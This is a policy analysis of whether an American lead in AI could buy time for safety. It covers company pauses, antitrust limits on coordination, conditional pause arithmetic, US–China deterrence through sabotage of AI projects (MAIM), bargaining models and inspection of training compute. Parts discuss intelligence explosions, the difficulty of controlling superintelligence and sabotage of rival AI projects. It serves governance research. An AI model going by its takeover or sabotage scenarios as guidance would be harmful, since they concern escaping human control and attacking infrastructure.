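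The companies also disagreed about how far AI had come. Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declared that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, pointing to GPT-6 Astra. Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, replied that Astra did not seem to meet even OpenAI's definition, which is AI that can do most economically valuable mental work. He kept to his forecast of a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. The exchange appears in 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), which summarizes Financial Times reporting. Companies that disagree about whether AGI has arrived could hardly use its arrival as a joint stopping condition.

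Legg called Amodei's proposal worth considering and said capabilities must not run ahead of safety. Two of his colleagues, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, found a worrying decline in how much of Astra's reasoning people could follow. They argued that competition may give companies less reason to keep models transparent, and that regulation could help. They still thought the industry could keep building more capable models if it designed them to be transparent.

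By October Hassabis sounded less willing to involve governments. In a Wall Street Journal interview summarised in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), he said that regulating something people do not yet understand would almost certainly produce the wrong rules, which would do more harm than having none. He also shortened his forecast for AGI to two or three years. If he is right about both, lawmakers may have very little time between understanding the technology well enough to regulate it and needing the rules.

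| Company | Words in September | Steps by early December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Support, and talk of a joint pause | Paused frontier training in August; delayed its most powerful models and scrapped a release in September |
| Anthropic | Proposed pacing | Delayed its next training run, paused general releases and began a 14-day waiting period |
| Google DeepMind | Support for the direction, with details to refine | No delay announced, it seems; credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models |
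| xAI | Support | No delay announced, it seems |

Constantin reports that DeepMind's statement about Gemini came only a day before Anthropic announced its delay. Anthropic is moving staff, including several of its most senior capability researchers, to safety-related work, and has held back general releases until it has better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse. These are real sacrifices, but OpenAI and Anthropic each chose their own measures and dates, and neither made its slowdown depend on what the other did.

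### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

American antitrust law forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may decide on its own to slow down, and all companies may slow down if a law requires it. The legal risk arises when rivals agree to hold back better products, because customers would lose the benefits of competition.

Companies that agree to slow AI for the sake of safety may still break antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work, but the Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about agreements to slow AI. One of them thinks the 1978 ruling may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition at all.

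AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep new competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Before the September debate, senators had tried to put a narrower exemption into the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

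Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, doubts that companies are sincere when they ask for safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a "ruse" in their Washington Monthly article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership.

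The suspicion is reasonable, because a joint speed limit could preserve the companies' current ranking and spare the leaders the expense of competing. One of the Chamber's experts says industries have long used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. But a limit that applied only to the most capable models would shrink the leaders' advantage, because smaller companies could keep working at full speed until they reached the frontier.

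Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption but wanted the agencies to give guidance. The Justice Department, for example, can issue a business review letter, which tells companies in advance whether the department would challenge their plan. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the argument over an exemption suggests.

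Companies might get approval for common testing standards much more easily than for an agreement to stop training, but they would have to stop training to use the national lead. Guidance would also come from an administration that has already mocked the idea, and Leicht notes that some people think the president could use antitrust law to block coordination.

### Stopping alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, even if competitors continued. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause. It reasoned that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

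Proponents of a national lead argue much the same about countries, that a leader with a rival close behind cannot be cautious without risking its lead. Anthropic's close rivals include American companies, so a longer US lead over China would not solve this problem for Anthropic.

Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates this reasoning with numbers. Suppose Anthropic believes that AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, but only 60 percent if a competitor does. By that estimate, if Anthropic alone stopped, the chance of a good outcome would fall by 20 percentage points. The conclusion depends on Anthropic being right that it is the safer developer, and its competitors may believe the same about themselves.

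This argument also depends on no other company joining a pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) responds to a post by Scott Alexander that argued against unilateral pauses. Irving argues that one company's pause could still work if the company resumes training when others fail to join. In his version, a frontier company announces that it has stopped all its frontier training runs, and perhaps small-scale capability research too. It moves the affected staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them.

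The company defines the pause for itself, around its existing teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating one definition for the whole industry. It then offers to refine its definition with other companies and governments so that they can adopt something compatible. Acting alone at first also avoids some of the antitrust problem, since the company has not yet agreed on anything with a competitor.

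Dearnaley's numbers show how much the condition could help. Let p be the chance that rivals join the pause, and suppose a joint pause would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 percent. An unconditional pause then beats carrying on if

95p + 60(1 − p) > 80,

which requires p to be above 57 percent. Now suppose the company resumes if nobody joins, and that the lost weeks lower its chance of a good outcome only from 80 to 78 percent. The condition becomes

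95p + 78(1 − p) > 80,

and p has to be only about 12 percent. The 95 and 78 are invented for illustration, but the general point holds: a company that can resume cheaply needs much less confidence in its rivals before it tries.

The larger a company's lead over its American rivals, the longer it can pause without falling behind them. If Company A leads Company B by two months, it could wait six weeks for an answer and still resume slightly ahead. If it waited three months, it would resume a month behind. B might also decide not to join the pause because it knows that A will soon start again.

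Irving admits that conditional pauses are not always easier to get than unconditional ones. A company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' responses, and companies rarely act on such evidence. For instance, if B cancelled one training run but started another, A's managers would have to decide whether B had joined the pause. A published definition of joining, a fixed date for the decision, and evaluators inside both companies would help.

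### Making the whole lead available

American frontier companies can use all eight months in the example only if they all slow down together. Congress could require this, for instance by capping research compute. Alternatively, the government could take over frontier development, or the companies could merge their efforts.

| Route | What it would change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | One rule would bind every American frontier company | Delay, since Congress may act too late |
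| Government-run project | One authority would control frontier development | Concentrated power |
| Merger of efforts | The leading companies would stop racing one another | Lost competition |
| Cap on research compute | Each company would do less capability research | Harmless research slows too |

**Legislation** would remove careful companies' fear of losing to careless ones, and companies would not need an antitrust exemption to obey it. Companies would keep working while Congress debated, so the lead would not shrink, but dangerous systems might arrive before the law passed. In September, Leicht thought Congress was unlikely to act in time. If the law let officials block particular models, officials would also have to judge how dangerous each model was, and those judgments would be disputed. Lifland expects many such disputes but still supports giving officials this power, because he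 trusts companies even less than officials to weigh the risks of the companies' own work.

A government-run project would make clear who could order a halt to AI development. It would also put the most powerful AI under the control of a few officials, who might care more about its military uses than about taking time to make it safe. The government would have to take over companies that now have public shareholders, or buy their cooperation, and the change could disrupt safety work for months.

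**A merger** would let the leading companies pool their chips and safety researchers, and no competitor two months behind could overtake the combined company. OpenAI committed to something similar in its 2018 charter, which says it will stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. But a merger would leave customers with fewer suppliers and would need approval from the same antitrust agencies. It would also leave fewer independent teams to notice one another's mistakes. A company left out could still race the merged one, so the merger would have to include every close competitor.

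A cap on research compute would spare regulators from judging individual models, but it would need a law or an agreement, and regulators would have to check which chips were used for capability research and which for serving customers. A cap set as a share of each company's compute would roughly preserve the companies' ranking, which might make it easier for the leaders to accept. It would also reward companies for buying more chips, since 15 percent of a larger stock allows more research. A fixed ceiling would remove that incentive but would let smaller companies catch up.

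The AI Futures Project estimates that a 15 percent cap would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. If China kept to its ordinary speed, that delay could more than use up an eight-month lead. The lead would last longer if domestic limits also slowed China, as Lifland and colleagues expect.

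## How China responds to an American push for the lead

Most estimates of how long the United States could pause assume that China keeps developing AI at its usual pace. An American push for a longer lead could change that pace. China might speed up enough that the United States gains no extra time for safety. But if the push leaves Chinese companies short of chips, China may slow down instead, which would lengthen the American lead further.

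### How the security dilemma works

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a classic article on international relations, explains how two states that only want to be safe can end up as enemies:

1. No world government protects either state, and neither can be sure who will lead the other in ten years.
2. One state arms itself to be safer.
3. The other is now easier to attack or coerce, whatever the first intends, so it arms too.
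4. The first state knows its own motives are defensive and assumes its rival knows this. It concludes that a rival who arms anyway must be planning aggression.
5. It arms further, and both are less safe than when they started.

The fourth step is a failure of empathy. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that any nation that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember the biblical line that the guilty flee when no one pursues them. Before the First World War, British ministers similarly saw their navy as purely defensive, while Germans saw that it could seize Germany's colonies and trade in any quarrel.

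Part of Jervis's account supports the case for a lead. States that could survive a rival's cheating have "a margin of time and error", he writes, so they can wait to see what the rival does before they arm. A country can have this margin without frightening others if it is merely hard to conquer. But if it is safe because it is stronger than they are, it can also exploit them, and they arm in response. An AI lead gives this second kind of safety, especially if its owner plans to turn it into military superiority.

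Jervis also expects less trouble when defence is easier than attack and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet with AI, because a model such as Claude Mythos Preview can find security bugs for both attackers and defenders.

Strictly speaking, the security dilemma concerns states that mean no harm. A rival is much less likely to misread a state that announces that it wants a decisive advantage. The Trump administration's stated aim is "global AI dominance", and the entente strategy would isolate adversaries until they accept the coalition's terms. Jervis's account implies that China would respond by securing its own supplies, moving faster, and distrusting American proposals for restraint. He also warns against the opposite mistake, which British leaders made in the 1930s when they treated Hitler as an insecure ruler with limited grievances.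 Their attempts to reassure him helped him.

### What China did, and what it was doing already

AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017. That July the State Council published its plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment". But the State Council had already listed AI among the priorities of its "Internet Plus" policy in 2015, so AlphaGo probably made the plan more ambitious rather than inspiring it. Neither match was part of an American policy of staying ahead, so impressive technology can alarm a rival even if nobody talks about dominance.

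The American chip controls of October 2022 were a deliberate attempt to hold China back. The dates mostly support Anthropic's argument that China's drive for its own chips came first. Beijing set up a national chip fund in 2014 and a second in 2019. A third, in May 2024, had 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two together. But the 2019 fund came after Washington restricted sales to the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei, so earlier American pressure may have contributed to it. The 2022 controls also gave Chinese AI companies, which had preferred Nvidia's chips, a reason to buy worse domestic ones.

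China has retaliated too. In The Cairo Review, the technology analyst Paul Triolo counts Chinese bans on critical minerals and rare earths among the drawbacks of the American controls. The clearest case came in December 2024, when Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States one day after Washington tightened its chip rules. The rare-earth limits of April 2025 are harder to attribute to the chip controls, because they were also a response to American tariffs.

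DeepSeek might have invented its efficient training methods even without a shortage of chips, though its success in January 2025 persuaded many people that the shortage had forced Chinese engineers to become more inventive. Efficient training helps a company with any number of chips. The hedge fund that gave rise to DeepSeek had also bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the export controls began, and DeepSeek trained its model on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. Still, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years below 20 percent. He complained that serving customers used up most of his team's compute.

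China has turned down some American chips it could legally buy, which is harder to reconcile with an all-out race. In April 2025 Washington banned sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and in July it lifted the ban. Chinese officials then questioned Nvidia about supposed security flaws and discouraged companies from buying the chip. In September they told large companies to stop buying another permitted model. After President Trump agreed in December to allow sales of the more powerful H200, Beijing approved only some early purchases. Chinese state bodies had been replacing foreign hardware for years, and American controls gave Beijing a good reason to extend that policy. Refusing chips slows Chinese AI and lengthens the American lead in the short run, but a China with its own chips would eventually have less to fear from export controls. Beijing may also have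 been bargaining for better chips.

The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 percent use of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The premier had announced an AI Plus initiative in March 2024, and the idea grew out of Internet Plus, so American pressure had little to do with its adoption goals. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, published in October 2025, also call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. American controls are a likely reason for that urgency.

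China would have pursued AI in any case, for its armed forces, its shrinking workforce and its companies' profits. American pressure has changed what China builds and buys, but there is little sign that it has made Chinese AI advance faster. On Wang's estimate, Chinese models trailed American ones by about as much in November 2026 as they had on average from 2023 to 2025. If the controls had spurred Chinese companies more than they held them back, the lag should have shrunk markedly by now. This is fairly good evidence for the fourth premise so far. It is much weaker evidence of how China would respond if the United States were visibly close to superintelligence, because Beijing would then have a stronger motive than it has ever had.

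### Whether Chinese leaders are racing to superintelligence

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public. Neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. The article cites the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations linked to the United States created almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. According to the article, some of them believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat for commercial reasons.

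Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports find Chinese experts expect a gradual contest, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. These experts also see open models as a way to win influence abroad. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that many scholars similarly see AI as a general-purpose technology rather than a particular weapon, and so tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole.

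Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than this suggests. Liang has described human-level AI as DeepSeek's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as his company's ultimate aim. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think Americans should assume that Chinese security analysts understand the stakes as well as American analysts do. They offer this as a prudent assumption and cite no Chinese documents.

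If China is already racing as fast as it can, an American push can hardly make it go faster, so the fourth premise holds. If China is mainly interested in wide economic use, the United States can keep its lead more easily, but it also has more to lose by provoking China to change its policy. China's purchases and published plans fit the second description better, though officials would have good reason to leave a secret superintelligence programme out of those plans.

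### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the beliefs that motivate a race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a military advantage decisive enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent, and that states understand this and put their own survival first.

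Under those assumptions, an American project threatens China's existence, so China has reason to attack it before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid a serious risk of war:

- China does not realise what superintelligence would mean. But then it is not racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- The United States hides its progress. This is unlikely to work, because the project would need enormous data centres, a great deal of power and many staff.
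- China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning. The race must then be so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

The third case bears on the margin for safety because a lead long enough to allow caution would also be long enough to make China despair of catching up. Espionage makes the problem worse, since China could keep pace by stealing American work and would have more reason to attack if good security stopped the theft.

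Winning the race would bring two more dangers. A lead can be decisive only if AI improves too quickly for rivals to respond, and that speed would leave engineers the least time to learn how to control it. If they did learn to control a superintelligence, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over China, which could end the democracy the project was meant to protect.

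Many people describe such races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers turn the race into a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does too. The table shows their illustrative payoffs for the United States.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10 | 0 |
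| United States races | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the chance that China holds back. For the United States, holding back is worth 10p, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent, so inspections would not have to be perfect.

That result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 assigned to racing while the other side holds back. If American leaders valued that outcome at 9, they would need to be more than 50 percent sure that China would hold back before doing so themselves. If they valued it at more than 10, they would race even if they were certain that China would not, and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei, who expects a democratic coalition to share the benefits of AI after winning, presumably puts the value far above 2.

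Katzke and Futerman's assumptions may also be too strong. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world, because rivals could steal the model, follow closely behind or keep a working nuclear deterrent. Katzke and Futerman can reply that without a decisive advantage there is less reason to race. That reply works against Aschenbrenner, who wants the lead partly for military dominance, but less well against someone who wants eight months to test a dangerous model and expects military power to shift slowly.

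China might also take superintelligence seriously enough to compete for it but not to start a war over it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons to expect this. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But the article adds that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that leaders might do so again if they saw a rival's intelligence explosion under way.

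Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic that a superintelligence project can be distinguished from ordinary AI. But in 2026 the most likely builders of superintelligence are commercial companies, which can use the same chips for research and for serving customers.

### Sabotage as the rival's answer

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper, starts from the same fear of domination. It is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect a threatened state to disable its rival's AI project, and they want governments to turn the threat of sabotage into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The other two parts of the strategy are keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists and staying competitive, for instance in chips.

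A state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. The main trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, in Time, asks American readers to imagine Beijing ahead and on the verge of recursive self-improvement. It says Washington might then threaten sabotage rather than give up power.

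A national lead may be useful only up to a point, because China might tolerate a United States eight months ahead in chatbots but attack one that had just begun an intelligence explosion, the stage at which Aschenbrenner wants to slow down. Deterrence could also produce caution by itself. *Against racing to AGI* favours deterrence partly because it slows both sides, whereas a race speeds both up. The article also warns that if data centres became secure against spies and hackers, deterrence would depend only on the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

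Critics doubt that the threats would work. Nuclear deterrence has an unmistakable trigger, but AI advances in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney see no obvious step at which China would decide to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to monitor one another's progress than the strategy's proponents admit. China would also risk retaliation. In 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders could decide that American dominance was the smaller risk.

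Mazarr adds that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without using nuclear weapons. He fears that each side would watch the other with near paranoia and that a misreading would lead one of them to attack. He proposes that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and protect their own well enough to survive an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these dangers come from building superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts their strategy. They compare sabotage to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, which did not depend on Iran attacking first. They argue that vague thresholds can also deter, since no rival has tested exactly how much damage to the American power grid would bring a nuclear response. They also cite forecasts that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving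 time to act. They leave Mazarr's point about the number of targets largely unanswered.

Milder sabotage is more plausible than the bombing. One reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article points out that stealing a model also disables a bid for dominance, because it closes the gap. China could do that without declaring a doctrine or risking a war.

### Chinese reactions to the pacing calls

It is unclear whether China rejected the American calls for pacing in September 2026. On 14 September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI. Global Times, a state-run newspaper under the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, reported in one article that he was responding to talk of a slowdown, and in another that he was responding to Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security.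 If the second account is right, he was not rejecting slower development.

Global Times itself was hostile. Its article *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) quotes the technology analyst Zhang Xiaorong, who thinks the leading companies want to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for everyone else. The article also notes that Amodei's essay appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plans to sell shares. Qi (2026) argues in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that the executives who wanted to slow down and the American politicians who refused shared the aim of containing China. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told Qi that "no company will actually slow down".

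State media choose which experts to quote, so these articles show what Beijing was willing to publish, not necessarily what its leaders think in private. The suspicion is not only Chinese, since David Sacks, a former White House AI official, also accused the companies of trying to capture their regulators. Ma's prediction now looks wrong, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed training.

But the proposal gave Chinese readers some grounds for distrust. Amodei asked for slower development and, in the same essay, for tighter chip controls and action against distillation. A government that cared only about staying ahead could have asked for the same things. Jervis advises a state that wants cooperation to reduce what its rival would lose if the state broke its word. Around 1960 some American analysts even argued that both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles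 better. Chip controls increase what China would lose, because it would have fewer chips with which to catch up if it agreed to slow down and the United States cheated.

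## Whether a lead makes an agreement with China easier

Proponents of a large lead also see chip controls as leverage. If the United States is ahead and can keep China short of chips, they expect China to accept safety rules that it would refuse from an equal. This part of the argument could hold even if the lead is too short to allow a useful pause.

### What strength means in a negotiation

A country has bargaining power if it can do well without a deal, has something the other side wants, or can make a credible threat. An American lead most obviously helps with the first, because a country that expects to win a race has less to lose by walking away from talks.

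The United States could offer China chips, or the share in AI's benefits that the entente strategy offers to countries that join. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes tying the quality of exported chips to that of China's own, to keep the American advantage in compute fixed instead of maximizing it. The article mentions reported Chinese orders for more than two million H200s. By November, however, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw few orders for the H200, the best chip China can buy with a licence, and said China was trying to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was probably many years behind in chips, so it might still want better ones.

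Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* says Washington can either treat its technology controls as something to trade with China or enforce them firmly, and predicts that it will take a middle path. Trading away a control would mean giving up the part of the US lead that the control protects.

### How a longer lead can rule out a deal

Suppose the benefits of advanced AI are worth 100 points, which the United States and China will divide. A catastrophe would leave both with nothing. A deal to slow down prevents the catastrophe, but delay and inspections reduce the benefits by 10 points, which leaves 90. Each side accepts a deal only if its share is at least as much as it expects to get from racing.

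Suppose that with an eight-month US lead, racing carries a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, so its expected benefits are 70 points. The United States expects 80 percent of them, or 56 points, and China expects the other 14. China will therefore accept any deal that gives it at least 14 of the 90 points, which leaves at most 76 for the United States. The table also covers a shorter and a longer lead.

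| American lead | Chance of catastrophe if both race | US expects from racing | China expects from racing | US share of the 90 points that both would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 50% | 30 | 20 | 30 to 70 |
| 8 months | 30% | 56 | 14 | 56 to 76 |
| 24 months | 5% | 90 | 5 | None |

A longer lead makes China more willing to make a deal, since it would accept 5 points instead of 20. But it also raises the United States' demand from 30 points to 90. With a 24-month lead, the two demands total 95 points, more than a deal can provide.

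The range shrinks because the table rests on the assumption that a longer lead makes racing safer, as proponents of the margin for safety expect. If the danger stayed at 30 percent however far ahead the United States was, the range would always be 20 points wide, and a longer lead would only move it in America's favour. In this example, a lead can win the United States better terms but never makes a deal more likely.

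The example also assumes that both governments agree about the danger. Suppose instead that, with an eight-month lead, American officials put the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent and Chinese officials put it at zero. The United States would want at least 56 points and China at least 20, so they could still agree. If American officials put the chance at zero and Chinese officials put it at 30 percent, the United States would want 80 and China 14, and they could not agree. The side that expects to win most of the benefits has the most to lose in a catastrophe, so its estimate of the danger has more effect on whether an agreement is possible.

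Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi Jinping said it must develop under human control. If those remarks reflect their beliefs, the two leaders are closer to the combination that prevents a deal. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which is consistent with expecting to win.

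### Why China might doubt an American promise

Even if an agreement suits both sides today, the weaker side has to consider whether the stronger one will still honour it later. The political scientist James Fearon described this commitment problem in 1995 as a reason states go to war when both would prefer a settlement. A state that is gaining relative power cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength.

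Suppose the two countries sign a deal when the United States is eight months ahead, with 66 points for the United States and 24 for China. If the American lead later grew to 24 months, the United States could expect 90 points by leaving the deal, and China would be left with 5. Let q be the chance that the United States keeps its word. China does better by signing than by racing only if

24q + 5(1 − q) > 14,

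which requires q to be above 47 percent. No court could enforce the deal, and an American president cannot bind the next one for certain.

In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a May 2026 opinion article in Townhall, Mark Beall recounts telling a Chinese counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Arms control did not cause the Soviet Union's collapse, but a Chinese official who connects the two will want more than a promise.

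The United States has a similar worry, that China could use a slowdown to catch up and then leave the deal in a much stronger position. A rule that kept the gap constant, such as the fixed compute advantage that AI Frontiers proposes, would reassure both countries about sudden shifts. The United States could also deliver some of the benefits early, so that China would have less to lose if the deal broke down.

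### Throttling as a threat

A constant gap would still leave China behind. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Lawfare, October 2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI industry, presumably by cutting off more chips and rented compute, to get a mutual deal. The article's subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, suggests an exchange in which the United States would refrain from throttling and China would agree to slow down.

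In the eight-month example, suppose throttling would cost China 6 of its 14 points. If the United States gained those 6 points, the acceptable range would move from 56–76 to 62–82 without widening. If throttling instead cost the United States 2 points, through lost sales and Chinese bans on minerals, the range would widen to 54–82. The threat makes a deal more likely only if carrying it out would hurt China more than it helped the United States.

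China must also believe that agreeing would end the restrictions on its access to chips. Three days before Trump and Xi met in November, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The United States does not seem to have offered to lift the restrictions in return for slower development. If it intends to keep them whatever China does, the restrictions may protect the American lead, but they give China no reason to agree.

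Goldstein and Salib's first claim may be too strong, since countries have accepted second place before. In 1922 Japan agreed to limit its battleships to three-fifths of the American and British level. But it resented the ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. If China would likewise abandon a deal that kept it second, a lasting deal would have to let it catch up eventually. The United States would then be trading its lead for safety, whereas Anthropic hopes to negotiate while the lead keeps growing.

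### Pausing first, or showing China the danger

Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development before negotiating, partly to show China that it is serious. A pause is a more convincing signal than a speech because a government that cared only about staying ahead would not want to give up part of its lead. But if China kept working at its ordinary speed, a six-month pause would reduce an eight-month lead to two months. In the example, the United States would then expect only 30 points if talks failed, instead of 56.

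So far only companies have slowed down, and American officials have signaled that they oppose a slowdown. Qi reports that in September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China. So Beijing had little reason to treat OpenAI's delays as an offer from Washington.

Noah Smith argues that China's leaders must first come to see advanced AI as dangerous. This seems right, because a government that sees no danger has no safety reason to sign an agreement. But when the United States expects most of the benefits, as in the example, convincing China alone of the danger may not be enough.

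China also finds American warnings hard to trust. In a September commentary on Huxiu, Li Yuhua compares the proposed joint slowdown to the Feast at Hongmen, a banquet in Chinese history that the host planned as a trap, because China would have to join or take the blame for refusing. If the rules relied on model tests, compute monitoring and outside verification, Li expects existing American standards to become the international template and make it harder for China to catch up. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry also criticised Amodei's September essay. An accident with a Chinese model would probably persuade Beijing more than any American essay.

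### What inspectors would have to check

Chips are the easiest thing to check. Few factories make advanced ones, so inspectors could compare production and sales records with what they find in data centres. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of power and give off heat, but a satellite image does not show whether one is used to train a new model or to serve customers.

To check training runs, inspectors would need access to the chips or the developer's records. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could then repeat a short stretch of training and see whether the result matched the developer's account.

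Inspectors would have to be very thorough, as a rough calculation shows. According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If each of Nvidia's H100 chips performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 32,000 of them could perform 10^26 operations in about three months. A country with 15,000 hidden chips could do the same in a little over six months. Research into better methods would be even harder to police, because many experiments need far fewer chips.

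A country that is well ahead in AI can tolerate imperfect inspection of an agreement, because a cheating rival would need time to catch up. China, as the follower, needs better inspection than the United States does, since undetected American cheating would leave it even further behind. Inspectors could also steal more secrets from the leader, while the follower may not want to reveal how weak it is. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who value safety talks because they give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could see that as a reason to say little.

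Parity removes some of these difficulties, because each side has about as much to hide and to learn as the other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to extensive on-site inspections in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, when their nuclear forces were roughly equal. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union had rejected the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. Soviet politics had also changed a great deal by 1987, so parity explains at most part of the Soviet shift.

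### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, without announcing an agreement. The table lists what their leaders have agreed to since then, none of which limits chips, training runs or the speed of AI development.

| Date and place | What they agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Lima | Humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | How either side would check |
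| May 2026, Beijing | A new round of talks on AI safety | What the talks should produce |
| September 2026, Washington | A regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Which incidents to report, and what happens next |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans must be involved in major military actions, by Bessent's account | How the pledge would work |

In the Lima statement, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* calls the statement a "modest accord". The United States had already adopted the same rule for its own nuclear forces in 2022, so the statement required nothing new of Washington, and it probably required little of Beijing. A shared fear of accidental nuclear war explains it better than American strength in AI does.

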